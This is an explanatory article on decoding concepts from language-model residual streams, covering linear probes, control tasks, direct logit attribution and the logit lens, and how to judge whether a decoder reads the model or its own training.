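# Decoding concepts from the residual streams of language models, and testing the decoders

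## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean to decode a concept from it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Between input and prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person looking at them. Decoding is the attempt to turn one of these lists into concepts a person can name, such as "Mexico" or "past tense". It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Much of the interest in decoding comes from AI safety. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that an intent such as deception may not show in the output.

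### The residual stream as a sum

*Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) includes the analogy prompt "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", which is correctly completed by "peso". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A rare word such as "krone" may take two tokens. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block gives every token position a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP block is a small ordinary neural network that works on each position separately.

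For decoding, what matters is how the blocks deliver their results. Each block adds its output to the vector that is already there. After layer $\ell$, the vector at a given token position is therefore

$$h_\ell = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + \dots + (a_\ell + m_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ is the token embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP block of layer $k$ at that position. This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one goes through it. An output stays in the total unless some later block adds its negative. The word "activation" below means the value of the stream at one layer and one token position, which is a few hundred numbers in a small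 model and can be tens of thousands in a large one.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations, in which each block also normalizes its copy of the vector before using it. For any one input, this amounts to a rescaling that analysts can fold into the block, so the sum still holds as written.

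The last token of the prompt is the colon after "Mexico". Its embedding is the same as that of the colon after "Denmark", apart from information about position in some models, so at the start the vector holds nothing about Mexico or money. Only attention can bring that information in from other tokens, because the MLP blocks process each position separately. *MicroLens* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing and editing the stream, describes a "handoff" at specific layers, where attention moves attributes of the subject to the last token. For that reason, most decoding work on prompts of this type uses the vector at the last token.

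Some newer designs do not use a plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews two of them. Attention Residuals give the stored outputs learned weights that depend on the content, and Hyper-Connections carry several streams in parallel and mix them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several, so the methods discussed here apply to the standard design.

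### Concepts as directions

Nothing in the architecture gives the individual numbers in the stream a meaning. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and different numbers everywhere. Decoders therefore look for directions instead of single coordinates. The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis, in its simplest form the claim that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

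$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \alpha_3\phi_3 + \dots$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that concept is active. We can estimate $\alpha_i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $\phi_i$, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers call $\phi_i$ a feature if they suppose the model uses it as a unit of information.

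*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week as a circle, and several models that add numbers represent them as a spiral. The weak version has a lot of support. LLaMA 2 7B has directions for gender, plurality and country–capital pairs, and Claude 3 Sonnet has a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction. When researchers amplified that direction, the model wrote about the bridge.

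But success with one concept does not guarantee success with another. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations of relations whose two terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but did not find them for rarer pairings, such as company and CEO. The relation "currency of" could belong to either group. The proofs about linear representations that Lee and colleagues review cover only the last layer before the unembedding matrix, while most decoding targets earlier layers. They conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems right, and the same condition applies to claims about a decoder.

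A direction can still be useful when the representations form a curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that the model Qwen compares numbers using linear representations, even though the numbers lie on a curve.

### Three features in two dimensions

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons (its internal units) as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit more features into the stream than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

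A clock face illustrates how this works and its drawback. Three arrows of length 1 start at the centre, with "Mexico" pointing to twelve, "past tense" to four and "music" to eight. Any two arrows are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is −½.

If only "Mexico" is active, at strength 1, the activation is the arrow pointing to twelve o'clock. The three dot products are 1 for "Mexico" and −½ for each of the others, so a decoder that sets negative readings to zero gets the right answer. If "Mexico" and "past tense" are both active at strength 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 1 that points to two o'clock. The readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the decoder finds the right pair but reads each at half its true strength, an effect called interference. If all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is active.

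Because the three arrows sum to zero, "Mexico" at strength 2, "past tense" at strength 2 and "music" at strength 1 also produce the arrow at two o'clock. Which mixture produced it cannot be determined from the activation alone, so a decoder needs an extra assumption. The usual one is sparsity, which means that few features are active at a time, so the mixture with the fewest active features is the best guess.

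*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. The paper trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then restore it. When the features were active most of the time, a network with room for five kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at angles to one another. For three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best solution is the equilateral triangle of the clock face, which gives each feature two thirds of a dimension by the paper's measure.

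Real streams have many more dimensions than a clock face. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, compared with ½ for the arrows above, so each pair interferes very little, though many small interferences can add up. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one. It also distinguishes two properties that are often lumped together as "linear representation": combining by addition and being readable with a dot product. Features can have the first property and still be hard to read off, as when two concepts are active on the clock face.

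All this makes superposition plausible for language models but doesn't establish it. Superposition would explain why neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### What could one find at the last colon?

If the model correctly continues the earlier prompt "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", what should a decoder find at the last token?

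The obvious candidate is the answer, "peso". It has to be present in some form at the final layer, since the unembedding matrix gives it the highest logit, but it may or may not be present ten layers earlier.

Another candidate is the key, "Mexico". The model may not need it at the last token to work out the answer, because earlier layers could look up facts about Mexico at the position of the word "Mexico", and attention could then pass only the currency to the last token.

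A decoder might also look for which concepts belong together, such as "peso" with "Mexico" and "krone" with "Denmark". A plain sum of concept directions cannot hold this information, because the sum for Denmark, krone, Mexico and peso is the same whichever currency belongs to whichever country. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives a similar example with digits. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same digits, so a plain sum cannot distinguish them, yet small networks learn to reverse such sequences perfectly. Something beyond the plain sum must therefore tie each digit to its position.

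Finally, the residual stream might represent the relation "currency of", which doesn't appear in the prompt and which the model has to infer from the Danish pair. Because the relation is two words long, it is hard to capture with a method that can return only single tokens. Bronzini and colleagues built their experiments around similar possibilities: that models represent all the concepts in the context, the key–value links, or only the output.

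### Four choices that define a decoder

What a decoder can find depends mainly on four design choices: the list of concepts it can return, the map from activations to concepts, the data used to train the map, and the rule for declaring a concept present. The main families of methods compare as follows.

| Family | List of concepts | Map | Trained on | Rule for "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the output vocabulary | The model's own tokens | The unembedding matrix, sometimes after a correction | Nothing further, or ordinary text for the correction | The token has one of the highest logits |
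| Sparse autoencoder | Learned units ("latents"), which someone names afterwards | A small encoder network | Activations alone, which it must rebuild from a few latents | The latent's value is above zero |
| Vector symbolic decoder | A chosen codebook, with one random vector per concept | A trained network into the codebook's space, then algebra | Activations paired with vectors built from the known text | High similarity to the concept's vector |
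| Verbalizer | Free text | A language model that takes the activation as input | Usually activations paired with text about them | The description mentions the concept |

A supervised probe is a small classifier or regression trained on labelled activations to predict a chosen concept. It also fits the scheme, usually with a very short list.

Variants within a family often differ in only one choice. The logit lens, the simplest vocabulary method, applies the unembedding matrix to an earlier layer as if it were the last. *MicroLens* also describes the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, which use the same list of tokens but a different map. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that small changes at a layer have at the top of the network.

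The rule for deciding whether a concept is present gets less attention than the map but can matter as much. If the rule is to take the top-ranked concept, the decoder returns a concept for any vector, even random noise. With a threshold, it can return no concept. Verbalizers have the same problem, and their output is more persuasive because a language model can write a fluent description of anything. A map trained on labelled examples may also supply the answer "peso" itself after "Mexico", whether or not the activation contains it.

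### Present, extractable, used

"The model represents *peso* at layer 20" can mean that the activation contains information about *peso*, that a given decoder can extract that information, or that the model uses it to produce its output. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) finds much the same division in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, where people have long used "representation" for all three.

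Saying that a concept is present in an activation tells us almost nothing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that training does not undo this. So in principle, the final activation at the last colon determines the entire prompt and everything that follows from it, including "Mexico", "krone", and the number of letters in "Denmark".

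The hard part is extracting the information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which tries to reconstruct a model's input text from its last-layer activations, attributes the difficulty to computing the one right answer efficiently. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the general problem with an intercepted message in cipher. By the standard definition, the message carries a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader with limited computing power gets none of it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family of permitted decoders. Any claim that information is extractable needs to specify which decoders can extract it.

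The choice of concepts also affects how well decoding works. Lee and colleagues recount a case with a small GPT trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the same type of probe on the same model to distinguish the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. The first result alone would have led them to conclude that the model did not represent the board linearly.

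Neither claim establishes whether the model uses the concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear map could recover a thing's broader category from four models, and whether the directions the map found controlled the models' word predictions. The categories were linearly decodable in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions only weakly affected the output, even where decoding worked reasonably well.

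Parts of a network can also affect its output when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. Swapping in activations from another image changed the prediction, even at positions where probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately at some positions where swaps no longer changed the prediction. So a failed decoding is poor evidence that a part of the network has no effect on the output.

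To test whether the model uses a concept, one has to intervene on the activation and observe how the output changes. In the running example, one could remove the "Mexico" direction at the last colon and check whether the logit of "peso" falls. However, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that when researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small drop in the logit might therefore mean that the model made little use of "Mexico" at that point, or that later layers recovered it from somewhere else.

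## How can one tell whether a decoder reads the model or its own training?

A decoder that has learned to supply "peso" itself scores as well on prompts about Mexico as one that reads the currency from the activation. Researchers tell the two apart with controls, typically runs in which a valid decoder should fail. A high score on such a run means the score doesn't depend on the model.

### The linear probe

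The simplest decoder with this problem is the supervised linear probe. For a concept with $K$ possible labels, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, the matrix $A$ has one row per label, and $b$ holds one offset per label. Each row of $A$ is a direction. The probe takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction and adds the offset, and the softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities. To train it, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activations, and adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities. The model itself stays fixed. The usual score is accuracy on texts that played no part in the fitting.

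When the concept is a number, the probe is a regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama-2 models and predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. They stacked the activations in a matrix $H$ and the coordinates in a matrix $Y$, and computed the probe's weights directly:

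$$\hat W = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top Y.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. For the largest model, the probe's explained variance on new places was 0.911, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average location.

The probe may have memorized its labels rather than read a map of the world from the model. An activation in these models has 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions, and the probe has a weight for each, so it can memorize a lot. The activation may only identify the current word, while the probe stores a table from words to labels. For some concepts, such a table is nearly enough to predict the labels. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that has memorized it for each word will seem to have found grammar in the model.

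### Labels drawn at random

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can memorize. They used ELMo, a language model of an older design, and a corpus in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 labels to each word in the vocabulary and used that label wherever the word occurred. If "krone" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence.

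ELMo can't represent these labels, because they have nothing to do with language. The only way to score well is to recognize each word and remember its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are their results in per cent for part-of-speech probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
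|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Going from the linear probe to the 1,000-unit probe adds 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 points on the random ones. A likely explanation is that ELMo's vectors for nouns have something in common, so one direction works for thousands of them and extra units add little. Words that were randomly given the same label have nothing in common, so the probe must learn each word's label separately, and extra units help it do so.

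The choice is harder when the larger probe is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but the same probe scored 93.0% on the random version of the task. The extra 3.3 points could come from syntax that the simpler probe couldn't read, or from memorization. Hewitt and Liang thought that the simpler probe did miss some syntax, and recommended keeping the larger probes but restricting them, for instance with far fewer hidden units. Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, did not reliably help.

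### How large should a probe be?

Not everyone accepted that simple probes are better. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should estimate how much information the activation $R$ carries about the label $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound on it:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average loss, which measures how much uncertainty the probe leaves. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should use the best available probe, whatever its size, and it is meaningless to ask whether the probe "learned the task".

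By this measure, however, the activations for a sentence are always exactly as informative as the sentence, since in principle they determine the whole input. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this, and therefore compared the activations of BERT, another language model, with vectors that identify only the current word. BERT gave the higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, its estimate was higher in all the languages analysed, but by at most 12%. So even researchers who prefer large probes need a baseline for their results.

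A compromise is to measure how easily a probe can extract the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Both the probe's complexity and its errors make the message longer.

Selectivity also has problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. The objection seems fair, because a probe can only look up a word's random label if the activation shows clearly which word it is. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this objection. ELMo's second layer gave slightly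 lower accuracy than the first but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that sufficiently flexible non-linear maps can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. The paper's maps reached a perfect score even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

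Linear probes can also mislead. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that even a random network, if it is wide enough, has accurate linear readouts for many different quantities. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two known input variables almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. They suggest also running the regression backwards, to measure how much of the variance in the activations the variables explain. At a width of 1,024, the two variables explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, and about 20% in a random one. This check is useful for small systems, but in a residual stream that holds thousands of concepts, any one of them would get a low score.

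Extra capacity often improves a probe only slightly. Gurnee and Tegmark's explained variance rose only from 0.911 to 0.926 with a non-linear probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes in 72 settings with 300 examples each, and a small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four of them. Non-linear probes can gain more of an advantage with more data. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), they brought no gain on a dataset of 565 examples, but on one of 15,384 they beat linear probes in all 12 comparisons, by up to 0.032.

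The debate has not produced a rule for how large a probe should be. Barez and colleagues advise using the least expressive probe that suffices and reporting its score on a control task. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control, and that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the property is absent.

### A probe that has memorized six countries

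A small example shows how a probe can pass one control and fail another. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and no direction for continents. We train a linear probe to return +1 for countries in the Americas and −1 for countries in Europe, using sentences about six countries. The smallest weights that fit are

$$w = e_{\text{Mexico}} + e_{\text{Chile}} + e_{\text{Brazil}} - e_{\text{Denmark}} - e_{\text{Poland}} - e_{\text{Norway}}.$$

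The probe is always right on new sentences about these six countries. In the shuffled-activation control, we replace each sentence's activation with one from another sentence chosen at random, and the probe's accuracy drops to about 50%. The probe passes this control because its score depends on the activations.

Now we try a sentence about Peru. The direction for Peru is at right angles to all six directions in $w$, so the dot product is 0 and the probe's output tells us nothing about Peru's continent. The same happens with every new country. The model represented which country the sentence was about, but the grouping of countries into continents was only in the probe.

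A second model, by contrast, adds a direction $a$ to the activation for every American country and subtracts it for every European one. The smallest weights that fit are now 6/7 on $a$ and 1/7, with the appropriate sign, on each of the six countries. Peru gets a reading of 6/7, which is correct.

A control task would not distinguish these two models. If we assign +1 or −1 at random to each of the six countries, the probe can fit the labels perfectly in both models, so selectivity is zero in both. Low selectivity makes accuracy on familiar countries poor evidence that a model has the concept, but it doesn't show that the model lacks it.

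### Five controls for any decoder

The same checks apply to decoders other than probes, though the details vary.

| Control | What passing it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations: the decoder gets activations from other examples | The score comes from label frequencies or from the decoder's other inputs | What the decoder uses in the activation |
| Random labels: each word or concept gets an arbitrary label | The decoder can memorize arbitrary labels just as well | Whether the decoder reads the concept or something correlated with it |
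| Random network: same architecture, untrained weights | The input tokens and the architecture are enough for the score | Whether training produced the concept or a correlate of it |
| Held-out concepts: the test uses concepts absent from the decoder's training | The decoder stores a separate answer for each concept | Cues that old and new concepts share |
| Text-only baseline: a classifier sees the input and no activations | The cues available to that classifier are enough | Whether a better text classifier would do as well |

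The shuffling test is the easiest of these to pass. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that, for a probe, shuffling the activations during training has the same effect as shuffling the labels. Either shuffle destroys the link between activations and labels. A decoder that also receives other inputs, such as a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation, needs to be tested on shuffled activations as well, because it might answer from the question alone.

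*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows that a probe can beat a shuffled-label control without revealing much about the model. Its probe for emotions reached 63.6%, against 10.6% with shuffled labels. But a classifier that saw only which words occurred in the text reached 54.6%, so 44 of the probe's 53 points above the shuffled-label score were achievable without the model.

A control with random labels is a stricter test if the probe can still use the suspected shortcut. Hewitt and Liang's control does this for word identity, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run, and activations from earlier positions help more often. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label,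 and a second shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they don't rely on position alone.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using random networks as a baseline. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper compares sentiment probes trained on every layer of BERT with probes trained on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. Random networks pass on a lot of information about their input, and sentiment depends heavily on which words occur, so a probe can learn to predict sentiment from a random network.

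This probe can't establish that BERT represents sentiment, though BERT may still do so. The same paper also tested the place-name result on a small model, Pythia-160m. Explained variance was already about 0.45 in the token embeddings, before any layer had run. Random layers reduced it to about 0.38, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible-looking features in random networks.

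Holding out concepts is often the most revealing check, and holding out sentences can't replace it. Gurnee and Tegmark realized that their probe might work like the one for six countries. If the model only marks which country a place is in, the probe can add up the countries' directions, each weighted by that country's latitude. To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe put places from unseen countries in roughly the right position relative to one another, but in the wrong part of the globe. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe memorizes the conversion into human coordinates.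 A hierarchy of regions in the model could also explain the result.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used several controls to test whether activations reveal that a model has memorized a text. A probe trained to distinguish one memorized text from a paraphrase is always right, because it can tell them apart by their tokens, so they trained on several pairs and tested on a text the probe had never seen. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%. A better control was to train a probe to distinguish two paraphrases, neither of them memorized, and its accuracy reached roughly 80% in the middle of Mistral-7B. The real probe did better still, but shuffled labels alone would not have revealed that much of its accuracy came from differences in wording. In Pythia-70M, the real probe's average lead over the paraphrase control was 0.323, but the lead was still 0.188 in a version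 of the model with random weights.

Some decoders can't be tested on held-out concepts. A probe with one output per currency, for example, can never return a currency it wasn't trained on. One can still hold out countries whose currency appears in the training data through other countries, or have the decoder predict properties that the held-out concepts share with the training concepts.

A text-only baseline takes little compute, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about the model only if it beats both the most common label and a classifier trained on the text. How far a probe can beat the text baseline depends on the concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone scored 0.904 for toxicity, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For sentiment they scored 0.83, against 0.97 for activations,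 because word counts miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

One can also test a decoder on texts whose wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with requests that call for different capabilities. Its probes got 60.45% of the requests fully right, compared with 35.91–38.64% for three text classifiers.

*Before the Choice* (2026) points out that such a comparison is of interest for how the model has organized the information in the text, not for whether it has added any. The result therefore depends on how good the text classifier is. A bag-of-words classifier is easy to beat, and a second language model reading the same prompt would be much harder.

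### What to check a decoder against

These controls would matter less if researchers knew what an activation contains. They have three kinds of ground truth, which differ in how much they reveal about the activation itself.

Synthetic vectors provide the strongest test. The researcher chooses the feature directions and their strengths, adds the scaled directions together, and gives the decoder the result. The researcher can then see every missed feature, false detection and error in strength. In the example of the six countries, we could tell that the probe was wrong only because we had decided what the model contained. The weakness of this test is that a decoder may do well because the synthetic vectors satisfy the assumptions built into it, such as sparsity, which real activations may not satisfy.

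Researchers can also test decoders on small networks trained on a task that defines a correct state at every step, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for three tasks. Probes recovered the odd-or-even state with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes stayed at 50%. On a harder task, which involves tracking rearrangements of three objects, the probe on a transformer reached 93.83%. It isn't clear whether the remaining errors come from the probe or the network, because the task determines the correct state but not how the network stores it, or whether it tracks the state at all. The Othello case that Lee and colleagues recount has the same difficulty, because researchers knew the exact board but not in what terms the network stored it. Networks built by hand avoid much of this problem but are even less realistic.

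Testing on ordinary text with known labels is the weakest of the three methods, because the labels describe the text and nobody knows whether the model computed them. If a probe labels a positive review negative, the probe may have failed, or it may have correctly detected that the model represented the review as negative. If the probe's answer matches the label, it may have read the concept or only the words. But this is the only method of the three that tests a decoder on the activations a full-sized language model produces as it processes text, and most published results depend on it.

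## What can be read directly through the model's output vocabulary?

The unembedding matrix comes with the model, and a researcher can use it to decode any vector in the residual stream without training anything. This avoids the main worry about probes, which is that they may have memorized the labels. But the model applies this matrix only to the final activation, so it isn't obvious what its output means for any other vector.

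### Splitting a logit into contributions

Suppose the model gives "peso" a higher logit than "dollar" after the prompt "Denmark : krone = Mexico :". Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributed to the difference between the two logits. A component can be anything that writes to the residual stream: the token embedding, an attention block or one of its heads, an MLP block or one of its neurons.

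Before the unembedding, the model normalizes the final activation $h_L$. The important step is a division by a single number $\sigma$, the scale, which measures how large the entries of $h_L$ are. The other steps are linear, so analysts fold them into the unembedding matrix. If $u_t$ is the row of that matrix for token $t$, then, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the input,

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h_L}{\sigma}.$$

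Because $h_L$ is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{u_t \cdot h_0}{\sigma} + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\frac{u_t \cdot a_k}{\sigma} + \frac{u_t \cdot m_k}{\sigma}\right).$$

Each term is that component's contribution. Ferrando and colleagues also split these contributions further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so one can calculate how much of its contribution came from the position of "Mexico". An MLP block's output splits into one term per neuron.

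A single logit means little by itself, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore often compare two tokens by replacing $u_t$ with the difference between their rows.

In a simple example, the residual stream has only two numbers. The row for "peso" is (1, 0), the row for "dollar" is (0, 1), and the scale is 1. The difference between the rows is (1, −1), so each component's contribution is the first number it writes minus the second.

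| Component | Writes | Contribution to "peso" minus "dollar" | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Attention head | (1.5, 0.5) | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| MLP block | (0.3, 0.6) | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The final activation is (2.0, 1.5), and "peso" leads by 0.5. This lead comes from the head. The MLP block reduces the lead by raising the logit of "dollar" by 0.6 and that of "peso" by only 0.3.

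### What a fixed scale leaves out

The split accounts for the logit exactly, but people usually want to know what the logit would be if the component had written nothing. Removing the component's output would also change $\sigma$, which depends on the whole activation, whereas direct logit attribution holds $\sigma$ fixed.

This can matter a lot. Suppose that $\sigma$ in the example is the root mean square of the two entries instead of being fixed at 1. For (2.0, 1.5) it is 1.77, so "peso" leads by 0.28 and the head's contribution is 0.57. Without the head, the activation is (0.5, 1.0), $\sigma$ drops to 0.79, and "dollar" leads by 0.63. Removing the head therefore changes the difference by 0.92, but the attribution accounts for only 0.57, about three fifths of the change.

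Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in attention heads' attributions in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final activation, normalized again, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's attribution. Over 1,000 sequences, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect. They then replaced the normalization with a fixed scale and fine-tuned the model to work with the change. The discrepancy fell to zero, as it must once the scale no longer depends on the input. A copy that was fine-tuned but kept its normalization had a discrepancy of 58%, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce the error.

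Some components affect the output mainly through the scale $\sigma$. The last MLP block of GPT-2 contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount, so they directly change the differences between logits very little. But they can increase $\sigma$, which shrinks all those differences and makes the model less confident. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, one neuron at a time, and the model's predictions got worse. In the version without normalization, the same change had no effect.

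Attribution may still be good at identifying which components matter. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its attributions for neurons in one MLP block by intervening on the direct path from the neurons to the logits. The two methods gave essentially the same results, differing only in magnitude. This check covers only one task in one model, but it is consistent with the GPT-2 Small result, which concerns the size of the effects and not their order.

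### The logit lens

The last column of the table shows what the logit lens measures. The lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream at an earlier layer, rather than to one component at a time. In the example, "dollar" leads by 0.2 at the start, "peso" leads by 0.8 after the head, and peso's lead shrinks to 0.5 after the MLP block. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component changes the gap between the two words.

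The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the lens by applying it to the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, as the model read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens in the earliest layers were often nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general type, then better guesses that were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", the lens showed "million" in the middle of the network, but the final prediction was a comma.

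Nothing in the architecture guarantees readable results. Each layer could rotate the vector, and the model could make the same predictions while the lens returned gibberish. The post gives two reasons why this doesn't happen. Each block only adds to the stream, so the directions keep their meaning unless changing them lowers the training loss. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are only tendencies, and in some models the lens gives implausible results at earlier layers, so researchers have built lenses that correct for differences between layers.

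One of nostalgebraist's examples shows how much the lens can miss. The text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicts the second "plasma". At that position, the lens ranks the word first only in the very last layers. The model must have kept information about the word somewhere before then, since it was able to copy it. In the post, nostalgebraist warns that the lens shows only part of what is in the activations.

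In practice, lens readings do not exactly match the running total of the contributions, because the two are scaled differently. In TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of analysis, attribution divides every component by the same stored scale, while the logit lens recomputes the scale at each layer (annotated code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, 2026). With the root-mean-square scale from before, the running totals in the example are −0.11, +0.45 and +0.28, while the lens gives −0.63, +0.59 and +0.28. Both methods put the same token ahead at each step, but subtracting successive lens readings does not recover the contributions.

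The documentation also gives an example using a very small model and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". At the embedding, 4,442 tokens rank above " road". Two layers before the end, only 78 do. The number rises to 387 one layer later, then falls to 6 at the output. A token's low rank in the middle of the network is therefore weak evidence of its final rank.

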